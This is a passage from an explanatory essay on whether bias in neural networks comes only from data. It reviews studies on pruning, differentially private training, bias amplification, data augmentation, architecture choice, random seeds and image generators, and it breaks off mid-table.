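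The results for age are clearer. Errors rose by 36 percent for older people and 21 percent for younger people. False positives doubled for older men and rose by 5 percent for younger men.

The paper also describes a way to look for such damage without group labels. For each picture, the researchers compared the most common answer from the 30 pruned networks with the most common answer from the 30 full ones. A person can inspect the pictures where the two differ instead of the whole dataset. At 95 percent pruning, they differed on 5,057 pictures, in which rare attributes were overrepresented. After quantisation to 8 bits, the answers differed on only about 400.

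Some of CelebA's labels are a poor basis for this kind of test. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) points out that even people find attributes such as "pointy nose" hard to judge. It also found that networks amplify bias even without pruning, so compression is not the only cause.

More recent work on speech recognition shows that the effect on gaps between groups depends on how a model is compressed. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) compressed OpenAI's Whisper in three ways. Pruning half the weights using the Wanda method more than doubled the gap between Black and Asian speakers. *Distillation*, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, narrowed the gaps between accents, though one ethnic comparison was an exception. Quantisation fell between the two, and its effect on errors was smaller in larger models.

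Other studies disagree about which method is safest. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two comparisons of language models in which pruning was riskier than quantisation, but also a study of speech networks in which one form of pruning reduced bias and distillation made gender bias worse. A survey, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), suggests that pruning can help because a smaller network has less capacity to encode the demographic cues behind unfair predictions. The same survey cites an experiment with voice-command detectors in which pruning more than half the weights sharply widened the gap between women and men. According to *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), the results of distillation depend heavily on the large network, because the small one inherits its biases. A developer therefore can't tell from the method alone which group will be worse off,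 and has to test the compressed model.

### Training with privacy

A trained network can reveal details of the examples it learned from. *Differential privacy* limits this leakage by requiring that no single example make much difference to the result. Formally, a training method M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

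Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The standard way to train a network under this rule, called DP-SGD, changes each training step:

1. For each example, calculate the *gradient*, the list of changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on that example fastest.
2. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit, shrink it to that limit. This is called clipping.
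3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise, and adjust the weights accordingly.

Clipping puts rare groups at a disadvantage. A network usually does worse on kinds of examples it has seldom seen, and bigger errors produce longer gradients. Suppose a common example has a gradient of length 3 and a rare one has a gradient of length 12. A limit of 1 cuts both to length 1, so the rare example no longer has four times the influence of the common one, but the same amount. The noise then does more damage to the rare group, which has few examples in each step to outweigh it.

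Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, used handwritten digits to separate the effects of gradient clipping and added noise. They cut the number of training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. Ordinary training still reached 97 percent accuracy on 8s, compared with 99 percent on 2s. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93 percent, as did noise alone. Using both lowered it to 77 percent, while accuracy on 2s was still 98 percent. Training for longer did not close the gap.

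The researchers found the same pattern with people. In a gender-guessing experiment using 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, private training reduced accuracy more on the darker faces. This result is less certain than the one with digits because the darker faces came from a different collection, which may have contributed to the gap, and a test set of 5,000 pictures with the same mix contains only about 83 darker faces. A third experiment used 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training reduced accuracy much more on the African-American English tweets, although the researchers had again made the smaller group small themselves.

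How much accuracy a group loses under private training depends on more than the group's size. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a private network to classify animals and plants, it did well on reptiles even though the training data contained relatively few of them. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found a case in which private training reduced accuracy more for men than for women, although the ordinary model had been less accurate for women. Its explanation is that the effect also depends on how complex each group's data are for the model being trained.

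*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) trained private models on CelebA with many combinations of settings and found that higher overall accuracy went with smaller gaps between groups. Settings that worked well for ordinary training were sometimes much less accurate and less fair for private training. Some of the gap in a private system may therefore come from careless tuning, which an engineer can correct without giving up privacy. The engineer can also switch to another private method, such as PATE. *SoK* (2023), a survey, reports that PATE affected groups less unequally than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy.

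### When a classifier exaggerates its data

Compression and privacy are optional extras, but bias amplification can occur in ordinary training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a program that looks at a photograph and names both the activity and the person doing it. They measured bias with a simple fraction. If c(o, g) is the number of pictures in which activity o appears with gender g, then

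b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

The amplification for an activity is the majority gender's share of the people doing it in the program's answers, minus that gender's share in the training data, where the majority is also determined. Women were 66 percent of the people cooking in the training data and 84 percent in the program's answers, so the amplification for cooking is 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18.

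Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification across 212 activities was 0.05, and fewer than half showed any. The average was higher, 0.072, for activities in which one gender made up more than 70 percent of the training pictures. But women's share of the people serving food or drink rose from about 60 percent in the training pictures to 88 percent in the program's predictions. The program also labeled everyone tuning an instrument as a man, although the training data had about one woman for every seven men.

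If a cook's gender is hard to see in a photograph, a program trained to be right as often as possible will guess "woman" every time, like the program that always answered "dog".

Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification without changing the data or retraining the program. They adjusted its answers collectively so that the balance of men and women for each activity stayed within 5 percentage points of the balance in the training data. This cut average amplification by 40.5 percent for activities, and by 47.5 percent in a second test with objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The adjustment cannot remove bias already in the training data, because it aims to match that data's balance of men and women.

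In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues at Meta, formerly Facebook, looked for the conditions under which models amplify bias. They used artificial groups to control the bias exactly. They split pictures of everyday things into two classes and inverted the colours of some. The inverted pictures formed one group and the normal pictures the other. In a typical experiment, 80 percent of the normal pictures and 20 percent of the inverted ones belonged to the first class.

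Their measure compares the rates of each answer within each group. If a network put 85 percent of the normal pictures and 15 percent of the inverted ones in the first class, each rate would have moved 5 points in the direction of the existing bias, for an amplification of 0.05. A negative value means the network weakened the bias.

With the data held fixed, several training choices changed the result:

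- *Capacity.* Both very small and very large networks amplified bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on the easiest clue, which here was the inversion, while a large one has room to use the inversion as well as the object and so becomes more confident.
- *Weight decay.* This form of regularisation penalises large weights. The strength that gave the least amplification was almost three times the strength that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tuned only for accuracy would have accepted some avoidable bias.
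- *Training time.* Amplification was strongest early in training, when the network had learned to spot inverted pictures but not yet to tell the objects apart. It then fell, and rose slightly at the end.

The early peak depends on whether the group is easier to recognise than the class. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the objects formed the groups, the network's bias was at first weaker than the bias in the data. In another experiment they overlaid two pictures, one showing the class and one showing the group, and varied how visible each was. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to see than the class. Many real tasks may be like this, since a person's sex or skin colour is often easier to see in a photograph than the thing a system is supposed to recognise. But the experiments used two artificial groups and yes-or-no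 answers, so the effects may differ in size for real groups of people.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training settings also matter for real groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared *optimisers*, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. On CelebA, a plain method called SGD gave higher accuracy and smaller gaps between groups than Adam, a popular alternative. On Fitz17k, a set of skin-disease pictures, Adam did better. The choice of optimiser, which few people would think of as a decision about fairness, affected fairness more strongly and more consistently than the size of the model did.

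### The paper LeCun co-wrote in 2022

Two years after the Twitter dispute, LeCun co-authored a paper with evidence that training choices can shift errors between classes while the dataset stays the same. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) reports results from networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories such as "barn spider" and "academic gown". These are classes of objects, not groups of people, and the paper does not test for demographic bias.

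The experiments varied regularisation. One common form is *data augmentation*, which alters the training pictures at random so that the network never trains on exactly the same one twice. *Random cropping*, for example, cuts out part of a picture and enlarges it. Balestriero and colleagues lowered the minimum share of the picture that a crop could keep from 100 percent to 8 percent, and trained 20 networks at each setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, which is why engineers use it. But introducing cropping lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68 to 46 percent, and accuracy on academic gowns fell steadily from 62 to 40 percent as cropping became stronger.

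They explain this by whether the object is still recognisable after cropping. Some objects remain recognisable in a crop that keeps 8 percent of the picture, while others become hard to recognise once half is gone. The network nevertheless gets the original label with every crop. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of each of two classes, and the object is still visible in 95 percent of the crops from the first class but only 60 percent of those from the second. Cropping then turns a balanced dataset into an unbalanced one, with 950 useful examples of the first class and 600 of the second. The other 400 crops from the second class train the network to apply that class's label to background.

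Balestriero and colleagues found that weight decay and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also raised accuracy on some classes and lowered it on others, even though neither alters the pictures. They used a statistical test to find classes that regularisation had failed to help. In a widely used network called ResNet-50, at 99 percent confidence, the test flagged 2.6 percent of classes for cropping and 15.3 percent for weight decay, where chance could account for about 1 percent. In a newer network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, it flagged no classes for cropping and 63.9 percent for weight decay. A figure that high may mean that the weight decay suited this network badly in general, rather than helping some classes at the expense of others.

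No single cropping limit is best for every class. The usual limit of 8 percent gave an average accuracy of 77.14 percent, and the best single limit gave 77.29 percent. With the best limit for each class, the average would have been 79.37 percent. When only the pictures of classes that benefit were cropped, accuracy on the other classes still fell just as fast, even though the network had never seen a cropped picture of them.

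The damage also carried over to a new task. The team froze the networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a final layer to recognise 10,000 kinds of plants and animals in another dataset, iNaturalist. For one of these kinds, accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent when the original training had included random cropping. The ImageNet data were the same in every run, so a developer reusing the network trained with cropping would inherit the effect of that setting. A defender of LeCun could still trace most other inherited biases to the earlier network's data.

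The paper doesn't retract LeCun's claim. Its main text doesn't mention the dispute, and he had already listed a model's design and objective among the causes of bias. But the results weaken the argument that data is the primary source of bias when methods are generic, since weight decay is a very generic method and still affected classes unequally. They also count against the idea that showing each category equally often is enough, because most ImageNet classes have the same number of training pictures.

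### How much of the damage was real

Balestriero also co-wrote a follow-up that found the damage was smaller than it had seemed. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and scored it with corrected labels, which accept more than one answer for a picture that shows several objects or fits several names. With the original labels, strong cropping lowered accuracy by more than 4 points in 83 classes. With the corrected labels, it did so in only 37 classes, and none lost more than 11 points. The networks were most accurate on barn spiders, the 2022 paper's leading example, when the cropping was strongest.

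The researchers then examined which classes the networks confused, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable. About 16 percent of the confusions were hardly mistakes, because they were between names for practically the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Another 21 percent involved objects that appear together, such as an academic gown and the flat cap worn with it, and 53 percent involved similar but distinct objects, such as a violin and a cello. The remaining 10 percent were clear mistakes between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

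A defender of LeCun can fairly say that much of the damage came from faulty labels, and so from the data. The rest was an effect of training, and Kirichenko and colleagues found why the 2022 remedy had failed. A crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel, and the network learns to label it as a car. It then labels pictures of wheels as cars too, however carefully the engineer treats the wheel pictures. The solution is to crop the car pictures less. The team reduced cropping for the 50 classes to which the network had begun to wrongly assign the most images.

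| Cropping during training | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 worst-affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the classes it hurts (the 2022 remedy) | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Milder for the 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The last policy recovered almost half of the accuracy that the worst-affected classes had lost to strong cropping, and it left the overall average nearly unchanged. It required no new images, but someone had to measure the errors for each class. This is easy when the classes are the dataset's labels and much harder when they are groups of people that the data doesn't label.

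Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, tested whether the effect was limited to ImageNet. They found it in all three datasets of much smaller images that they used, though it began at different amounts of cropping. Among pictures of clothes, accuracy on sandals was highest, at 99.4 percent, when cropping removed 36 percent of the picture. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86 percent when cropping removed only 10 percent, and was near zero when it removed 43 percent. Using a Swin transformer, which has a very different architecture, delayed the decline but did not prevent it. They trained only four networks per setting, so small differences between classes may be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy on coats is too large for chance to explain.

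### Whether training only magnifies an imbalance in the data

LeCun's defenders can reasonably answer most of these experiments by pointing out that the data were unbalanced before training began. Blond men were rare in CelebA, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had removed most of their 8s, and two thirds of the cooks were women. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when inverted pictures were equally common in both classes. On this view, training amplifies a bias already in the data, so with balanced data there would be no bias to amplify.

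Changing the balance helps in some of these cases. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) modified private training to sample small groups more often, and the gaps between groups shrank on every dataset tested. On CelebA, this lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points for most of the privacy levels tested.

But Hall and colleagues found zero amplification partly because of how they set up the experiment. They created groups by inverting pictures, which barely changes how hard the pictures are to recognise, and their measure counts only the growth of existing associations. Real groups can differ in difficulty even when they are equally common. Most ImageNet classes have equal numbers of pictures, yet cropping and weight decay still affected them unequally. Tianlu Wang and colleagues trained networks to name objects and activities, and these networks also strengthened associations with gender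 after the team had balanced the labels.

The ImageNet result is weaker evidence about people than about objects. Much of the damage there came from confusion between related answers, such as "car" and "wheel", whereas a person's group is usually not one of the answers a system can give. A direct test would train networks on equal numbers of people from each group, with the groups about equally hard to recognise, and vary only the regularisation. Until someone runs that test, the objection is more plausible for demographic groups than for classes of objects.

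Even when a bias originates in the data, training choices can change its size. With the same 500 examples of the digit 8, private training made the accuracy gap between 8s and 2s about ten times as wide. More 8s would have helped, but an engineer who can't get them can still change how she trains the model. For instance, using larger batches of examples at each step narrowed the gap but gave up some privacy.

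## Whether network architecture favours some groups

LeCun's most specific statement about design was that choosing between logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network will not make a system "intrinsically" biased towards certain people. An architecture that favoured one group whatever data it learned from would contradict him. An architecture might instead produce a wider gap between groups than another would when trained on a particular dataset. That would be compatible with his statement, which only rules out intrinsic bias, but it would still matter to an engineer choosing an architecture for that dataset.

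Suppose a system takes three pixels, each dark or light, and outputs yes or no. The third pixel shows which of two equally common groups a person belongs to. For group A, the right answer is yes whenever the first pixel is dark. For group B, it is yes when exactly one of the first two pixels is dark. Logistic regression adds up weighted pixels and compares the total with a threshold. It can get all four patterns of the first two pixels right for group A, but at most three for group B, because if each dark pixel alone takes the total over the threshold, two dark pixels do so too.

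A fully connected network with one middle layer can get every pattern right for both groups. Since the data are also balanced and correctly labelled, the gap comes from choosing logistic regression. Logistic regression favours whichever group follows the kind of rule it can represent, so it would favour group B if the groups swapped rules.

### Twenty-nine architectures on balanced data

Testing David Ha's argument that architectures are not neutral requires comparing architectures on the same balanced data. Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2022) did this for face recognition in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*. They trained 29 architectures on gender-balanced subsets of CelebA and VGGFace2, a larger collection with 3.1 million pictures of 9,131 people. Most were convolutional networks, and some were vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate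 to one another. The team tried 9 to 13 combinations of loss function, optimiser and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for each architecture, for a total of 355 training runs.

The networks had to find a person in a gallery of many people. Like the algorithms NIST tested, each network compares photographs as lists of numbers, and it makes an error if the closest other photograph shows somebody else. The *rank* of a photograph is the number of pictures of other people that are closer to it than the nearest picture of the same person, so a rank of 0 means a correct answer. The main measure of bias is *rank disparity*:

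rank disparity = |average rank for men − average rank for women|

Suppose three photographs of men have ranks of 0, 0 and 3, and three of women have ranks of 0, 2 and 7. The averages are 1 and 3, so the rank disparity is 2. If the 7 were a 1, both averages would be 1 and the disparity would be zero, but the network would still misidentify two of the women and one of the men.

Among models with an error rate below 30 percent, the correlation between error and rank disparity was only 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. The most accurate models had low disparity on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA. An engineer who picks a network for its accuracy may therefore get a larger disparity than necessary, even with equal numbers of men and women in the data.

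Dooley and colleagues conclude that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Their measure, rank disparity, can't establish this because it ignores which group a network favours, so it can be the same for a network that favours men and one that favours women.

### A search for fairer networks

The team then used an automated search to find designs with both low error and low disparity. They started from Dual Path Networks (DPN), the architecture with the lowest error on both datasets, and replaced the three operations in its repeating block. Each operation had nine options, which gave 729 possible architectures. Results from earlier trials determined which architectures to test next. The search produced three new networks for CelebA and one for VGGFace2.

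Dooley and colleagues compared these with existing networks, with and without three established methods for reducing bias. One method randomly changes some of the training labels of the group that does better. Another adjusts the loss so that training separates the faces of the group that does worse more widely. The third, SensitiveNets, is designed to remove information about traits such as gender from a network's lists of numbers. The table gives the rank disparity of networks trained on VGGFace2.

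| Network | No extra method | Changed labels | Adjusted loss | SensitiveNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| DPN | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| ReXNet | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Swin (a transformer) | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The new architecture did best without an extra method, but its lead over DPN was small. The paper gives DPN's error as 3.56 percent in one place and 3.98 percent in another, so it is unclear whether the new network, at 3.66 percent, was also more accurate. The effects of the three established methods depended heavily on the architecture. All three increased DPN's disparity, while two reduced Swin's.

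On CelebA, one new network with changed labels reached a disparity of 0.03, which the paper presents as a 98.9 percent improvement. This figure is hard to trust because the same method more than doubled the disparity of the other two new networks and roughly tripled or quadrupled their error.

The paper's other measures imply that, if the VGGFace2 test set was evenly split between women and men, the error rate for women was 2.4 to 2.9 times the rate for men in all four networks in the table, before any extra method was applied. For the new architecture, the rates would be roughly 5 percent for women and 2 percent for men. Changing the architecture altered the size of the gap but did not reverse it. Since such different designs all did worse on women, the cause is probably something they share, such as the photographs.

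The new networks were also more accurate than the existing networks on six other collections of faces. On a collection labelled by race, no existing network was both more accurate and fairer than the new ones. On one labelled by age, the largest accuracy gap between age bands was 18.8 points for the new VGGFace2 network and 21.1 to 28.9 points for the networks it was compared with. These results are good evidence that the search had not merely found a quirk of one dataset, though a gap of almost 19 points is still large.

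Dooley and colleagues suggest that the new design is fairer because it retains less information about gender. A second program could guess a person's gender from the last layer of the new network 70 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 91 percent for versions of DPN. A study of chest X-rays casts doubt on this explanation. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, attached different final layers to one fixed network. The features from its early layers contained the least information about race but produced the largest gaps between groups.

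### Settings and chance

The search chose the loss function, optimiser and learning rate together with the architecture, so the gains can't be attributed to the architecture alone. These settings can greatly affect accuracy. When Dooley and colleagues trained DPN on VGGFace2 and tested it on another collection, it was 93 percent accurate with one optimiser and 79 percent with another. But its gap between age bands barely changed, at 22.5 and 21.1 points, while ReXNet's was 28.9. In this small comparison, the gap depended more on the architecture than on the optimiser.

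Chance also affects the results, because training involves random choices determined by a number called the *seed*. Dooley and colleagues retrained their best models with three seeds and found very large differences between runs for some architectures, including VoVNet and DenseNet. In the larger comparison they generally ran each combination only once, so some of the differences between architectures may be due to chance.

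In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues measured how large such luck can be. They trained a small network 50 times on the same data, with the same settings, to predict whether people had high incomes. The gap between men and women varied widely from run to run, while overall performance hardly changed. Most of the variation came from the order in which the network saw the examples. If two runs had the same order but different starting weights, their gaps rose and fell together during training, with a correlation of 0.94. With the same starting weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.04.

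The last examples in training affect the gap between groups most, and predictions for under-represented groups change most easily. Ganesh and colleagues could shift accuracy from one group to another by reordering the data for a single pass. Dooley and colleagues used equal numbers of men and women, so their results may be less volatile.

The problem also affects large, recent models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a speech model that differed only in their random seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the worst results, the spread between runs was 2.7 times the margin of error calculated from one run. A researcher who trained two architectures once each could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of design. According to *Reassessing demographic bias in face attribute classification*, earlier comparisons of face analysis models often gave no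 margin of error.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Dooley and colleagues support their claim about inherent bias with an experiment on untrained networks, which they say are biased "in the same ways and extents as trained models". Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues reported the experiment in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022). They tested two kinds of untrained face recognition network, giving each random weights ten times. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, both kinds identified men more accurately.

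An untrained network can identify some people because it still turns similar pictures into similar lists of numbers. If two photographs of a man have the same background and lighting, their lists may be similar. Since these networks had not been trained, an imbalance in training data cannot explain why they did better on men. This is a counterexample to the idea that a system is biased only when its training data are biased.

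The gap may come from the test pictures rather than from an architecture that favours men. Suppose two photographs of the same man typically differ by 2 units, two of the same woman by 4, and photographs of two different people by 3. Any method that picks the most similar picture, even one that compares pixels without a network, will then do well on men and badly on women. Running a pixel comparison on the same photographs would test this. If the gap remained, the architecture would not be needed to explain it.

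Cherepanova and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than Dooley and colleagues do, writing only that bias has sources beyond those they explored. They also compared trained networks with people on face identification questions. Women were harder for both to identify, which suggests that the photographs are part of the cause. But the individual faces that people found hard were often not the ones the networks got wrong, so the reasons may differ.

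### Equal numbers and unequal difficulty

Balancing a dataset by gender will not make face matching equally difficult for both groups if photographs of women are harder to match. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) studied hairstyles as a possible source of the difficulty. Two men are easier to tell apart when only one has a beard, while long hair often covers part of a woman's face. The researchers tested a standard recognition network and one trained on equal numbers of men and women. Both did worse on women, and the balanced training brought no consistent improvement.

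They then took a set of police mugshots, removed pictures of people who were bald or had facial hair, and paired each remaining woman with a man whose hair covered nearly the same part of the picture. They measured the gap by *d-prime*, the difference between men's and women's average similarity scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, so zero means no gap.

| Network and photographs | Gap for pairs of different people, before and after matching | Gap for pairs of the same person, before and after matching |
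|---|---|---|
| Standard, Black people | 0.509 → 0.129 | 0.283 → 0.003 |
| Standard, white people | 0.246 → 0.185 | 0.208 → 0.004 |
| Gender-balanced, Black people | 0.410 → 0.085 | 0.375 → 0.042 |
| Gender-balanced, white people | 0.287 → 0.113 | 0.260 → 0.028 |

Neither network changed between the two tests, so the smaller gap came entirely from the choice of test pictures. Random samples of the same size did not generally produce such small gaps. The main exception is the standard network's gap for pairs of different white people, which shrank by only a quarter. The matched sets were also small, with 684 pictures each of white men and white women. Hair may not be the main cause in other photographs. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), which also found unequal accuracy after balanced training, considers makeup and face size and shape as well.

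Even if hairstyles count as part of the data, LeCun's remedy of making groups equally frequent would not change how each group wears its hair. Architecture could also play a role, since a network that relied less on hair might have a smaller gap between groups with the same photographs.

The test set can create or hide a gap between groups. Cherepanova and colleagues found that adding more women to the gallery made women harder to identify, because the networks seldom confused women with men, so each added woman was mainly a possible false match for other women. If a developer randomly splits a dataset with few women into training and test sets, the network learns less about women, but women are also easier to identify in the test because there are fewer possible false matches. These effects can partly cancel out, making the network look fairer than it is.

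### Different responses to the same data

The clearest evidence on LeCun's statement comes from *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022). Bell and Sagun, who worked at Meta, LeCun's employer, compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones, including LeNet, an early LeCun design. They made artificial groups with equal numbers of pictures by combining two classification tasks of different difficulty, such as telling flowers from aquatic mammals and telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores.

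Their method separates the difficulty of a group from what happens when a network has to learn both groups together:

1. Train a network on each group separately, and call the difference in accuracy the expected gap.
2. Train a new network on both groups together, and call the difference the observed gap.
3. Divide the observed gap by the expected gap to get the amplification factor, k.

For ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, k was 1.19 ± 0.12, and for LeNet it was 0.84 ± 0.04. If separate training gave accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, the 10-point gap would grow to about 12 points with ResNet-18 and shrink to about 8 with LeNet. But LeNet was less accurate overall, and Bell and Sagun suggest that the simpler models may have narrowed the gap by doing poorly on everyone. Making ResNet-18 wider brought k down almost to 1, so k can also differ between versions of the same architecture.

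Bell and Sagun ranked many pairs of categories by how difficult they were for each model. The rankings for any two models were positively correlated, but some correlations were weak. Difficulty therefore depends on both the pictures and the model.

In a test with real faces, they trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from FairFace photographs, with equal numbers and the same mix of ages for every racial group. The network did worst on Black faces, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider than expected from training on each group separately. For white faces, the differences from other groups were smaller than expected. Adding Black faces until they outnumbered those of every other group by 1.6 to 1 narrowed the gaps. Showing the network the existing Black faces twice as often also narrowed them, but by less. As in Matthew Gwilliam's experiments, training on unequal numbers of faces led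 to less bias than training on equal numbers.

Cherepanova and colleagues found a similar interaction in face recognition. They trained three architectures on CelebA while varying the share of men from 0 to 100 percent. With MobileFaceNet, a small network for phones, adding women improved accuracy on women about as much as adding men improved accuracy on men. With two larger ResNets, adding women helped less. But with every architecture, the accuracy gap between men and women closed when about 10 percent of the people in the training data were men, which would not have happened if an architecture favoured men regardless of the data.

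The evidence therefore supports the view that architectures respond differently to the same data. None of these experiments found an architecture that favours a group regardless of the data, so LeCun's statement is consistent with them if "intrinsically" is read strictly. But the evidence doesn't support his wider argument that data is the primary source of bias when architectures are generic, because different architectures trained on the same balanced data can produce gaps of different sizes between groups.

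Research on skin lesions points to the same conclusion. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) describes a search that adjusts the architecture, the training method and the mix of examples in each training step together. Applying the paper's fairness-aware training to four existing architectures reduced unfairness scores by 10.5 to 50.2 percent, depending on the architecture.

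### Transformers and convolutional networks

In *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) cite a finding that darker skin reflects 30 to 50 percent less light than lighter skin under standard lighting. They argue that convolutional networks rely on fine texture, which is harder to see on dark skin, and that transformers rely more on the overall shape of a face. This difference in reflected light occurs in almost every collection of photographs, so if they are right, convolutional networks could put people with darker skin at a disadvantage with nearly any realistic dataset. It would then make little practical difference whether people blamed the architecture or the data.

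They tested this on systems that check whether a face shown to a camera is live or a fake, such as a printed photograph. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, and a transformer, DeiT-S, on African and East Asian faces. ResNet18's error rate, averaged across live and fake faces, was 0.34 percent for African faces and 0.24 percent for East Asian faces. DeiT-S's rates were 0.66 and 0.53 percent. The convolutional network was more accurate for both groups and had a slightly smaller gap between them, which doesn't fit the argument about texture.

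The transformer did much better on Central Asian faces, which neither network had seen in training. It wrongly rejected 2.89 percent of live faces, and ResNet18 rejected 10.44 percent. But Ntung and colleagues report identical figures for Central Asian faces and for a test with silicone masks, which suggests that both results come from the same pictures and that ethnicity was not the only thing new to the networks. They also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of earlier training on other images. A small transformer without such training had an error rate more than three times as high for African faces as for East Asian ones, and restarting its training could lower its overall accuracy by several points.

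In some fields, the choice of network seems to make little difference to fairness. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* compared many pretrained networks on eye images, averaging three runs for each. The gaps between younger and older patients, and between women and men, were consistent across the networks. Developers who hope to narrow a gap by changing the architecture therefore need to test the change on their own task, running each network several times.

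## Where bias enters image generators and chatbots

In 2020, LeCun and his critics mostly discussed systems that learned one task from one dataset. Developers shape today's image generators and chatbots in several steps, and bias can enter at each of them:

1. *Collecting and filtering.* Developers gather text, or pictures with captions, mostly from the web. Programs then discard whatever looks like spam, abuse or bad writing.
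2. *Pretraining.* A language model learns to predict the next word, and an image generator learns to produce pictures that match captions. The result is a *base model*.
3. *Post-training.* The base model learns to follow instructions by imitating sample answers. People or other AI models then compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.
4. *Hidden instructions.* Once the product is in use, the developer can add text to each prompt that the user never sees, such as a request to show people of different ethnicities.
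5. *Sampling.* The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting controls how closely it sticks to the likeliest ones.

For language models, the last setting is usually the *temperature*, T. It replaces each probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model is writing a story about a nurse, and the next word is "she" with probability 0.7 or "he" with probability 0.3. At a temperature of T = 1, 70 percent of the stories have a female nurse. At T = 0.6 the share rises to 80 percent, and as T approaches 0 it reaches 100 percent. The data and the training are the same in all three cases. Truncation had a similar effect on StyleGAN's faces.

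Post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested Olmo 3, a language model whose developer has published every training stage. They gave it 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each at a temperature of 0.6, and counted how many requests got the same answer more than 65 percent of the time. The share was 17.8 percent for the base model, 35.8 percent after training on sample answers, 46.2 percent after preference training and 51.5 percent after a final stage. For two recent commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the shares were 77.7 and 54.5 percent.

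None of this measures demographic bias, but a model that keeps returning its favourite answer will tend to leave out smaller groups. Most of the repetition, however, depended on the wording. When the researchers put the requests into everyday situations, such as asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation, only about a quarter of the favourite answers stayed the same. The share of requests with a favourite that stayed the same rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent during post-training, so the most stable preferences seem to come mainly from pretraining.

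### Occupations in generated images

Wording also matters when researchers compare an image generator with its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a generator whose training pictures and captions were public. They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". A program then classified the faces as male or female. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

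|G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, women made up 25 percent of the training pictures and 10 percent of the generated ones. The distance from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points. This resembles the bias amplification found in image classifiers, but Seshadri and colleagues noticed that the training captions were very different from the prompts.

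More than half of the captions mentioned gender, and they did so more often when the gender was unusual for the job. Captions stated the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics but 30 percent of male ones. A caption with just the word "mechanic" therefore usually belongs to a picture of a man, and a prompt with just that word resembles those captions. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10 percent were women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

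| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
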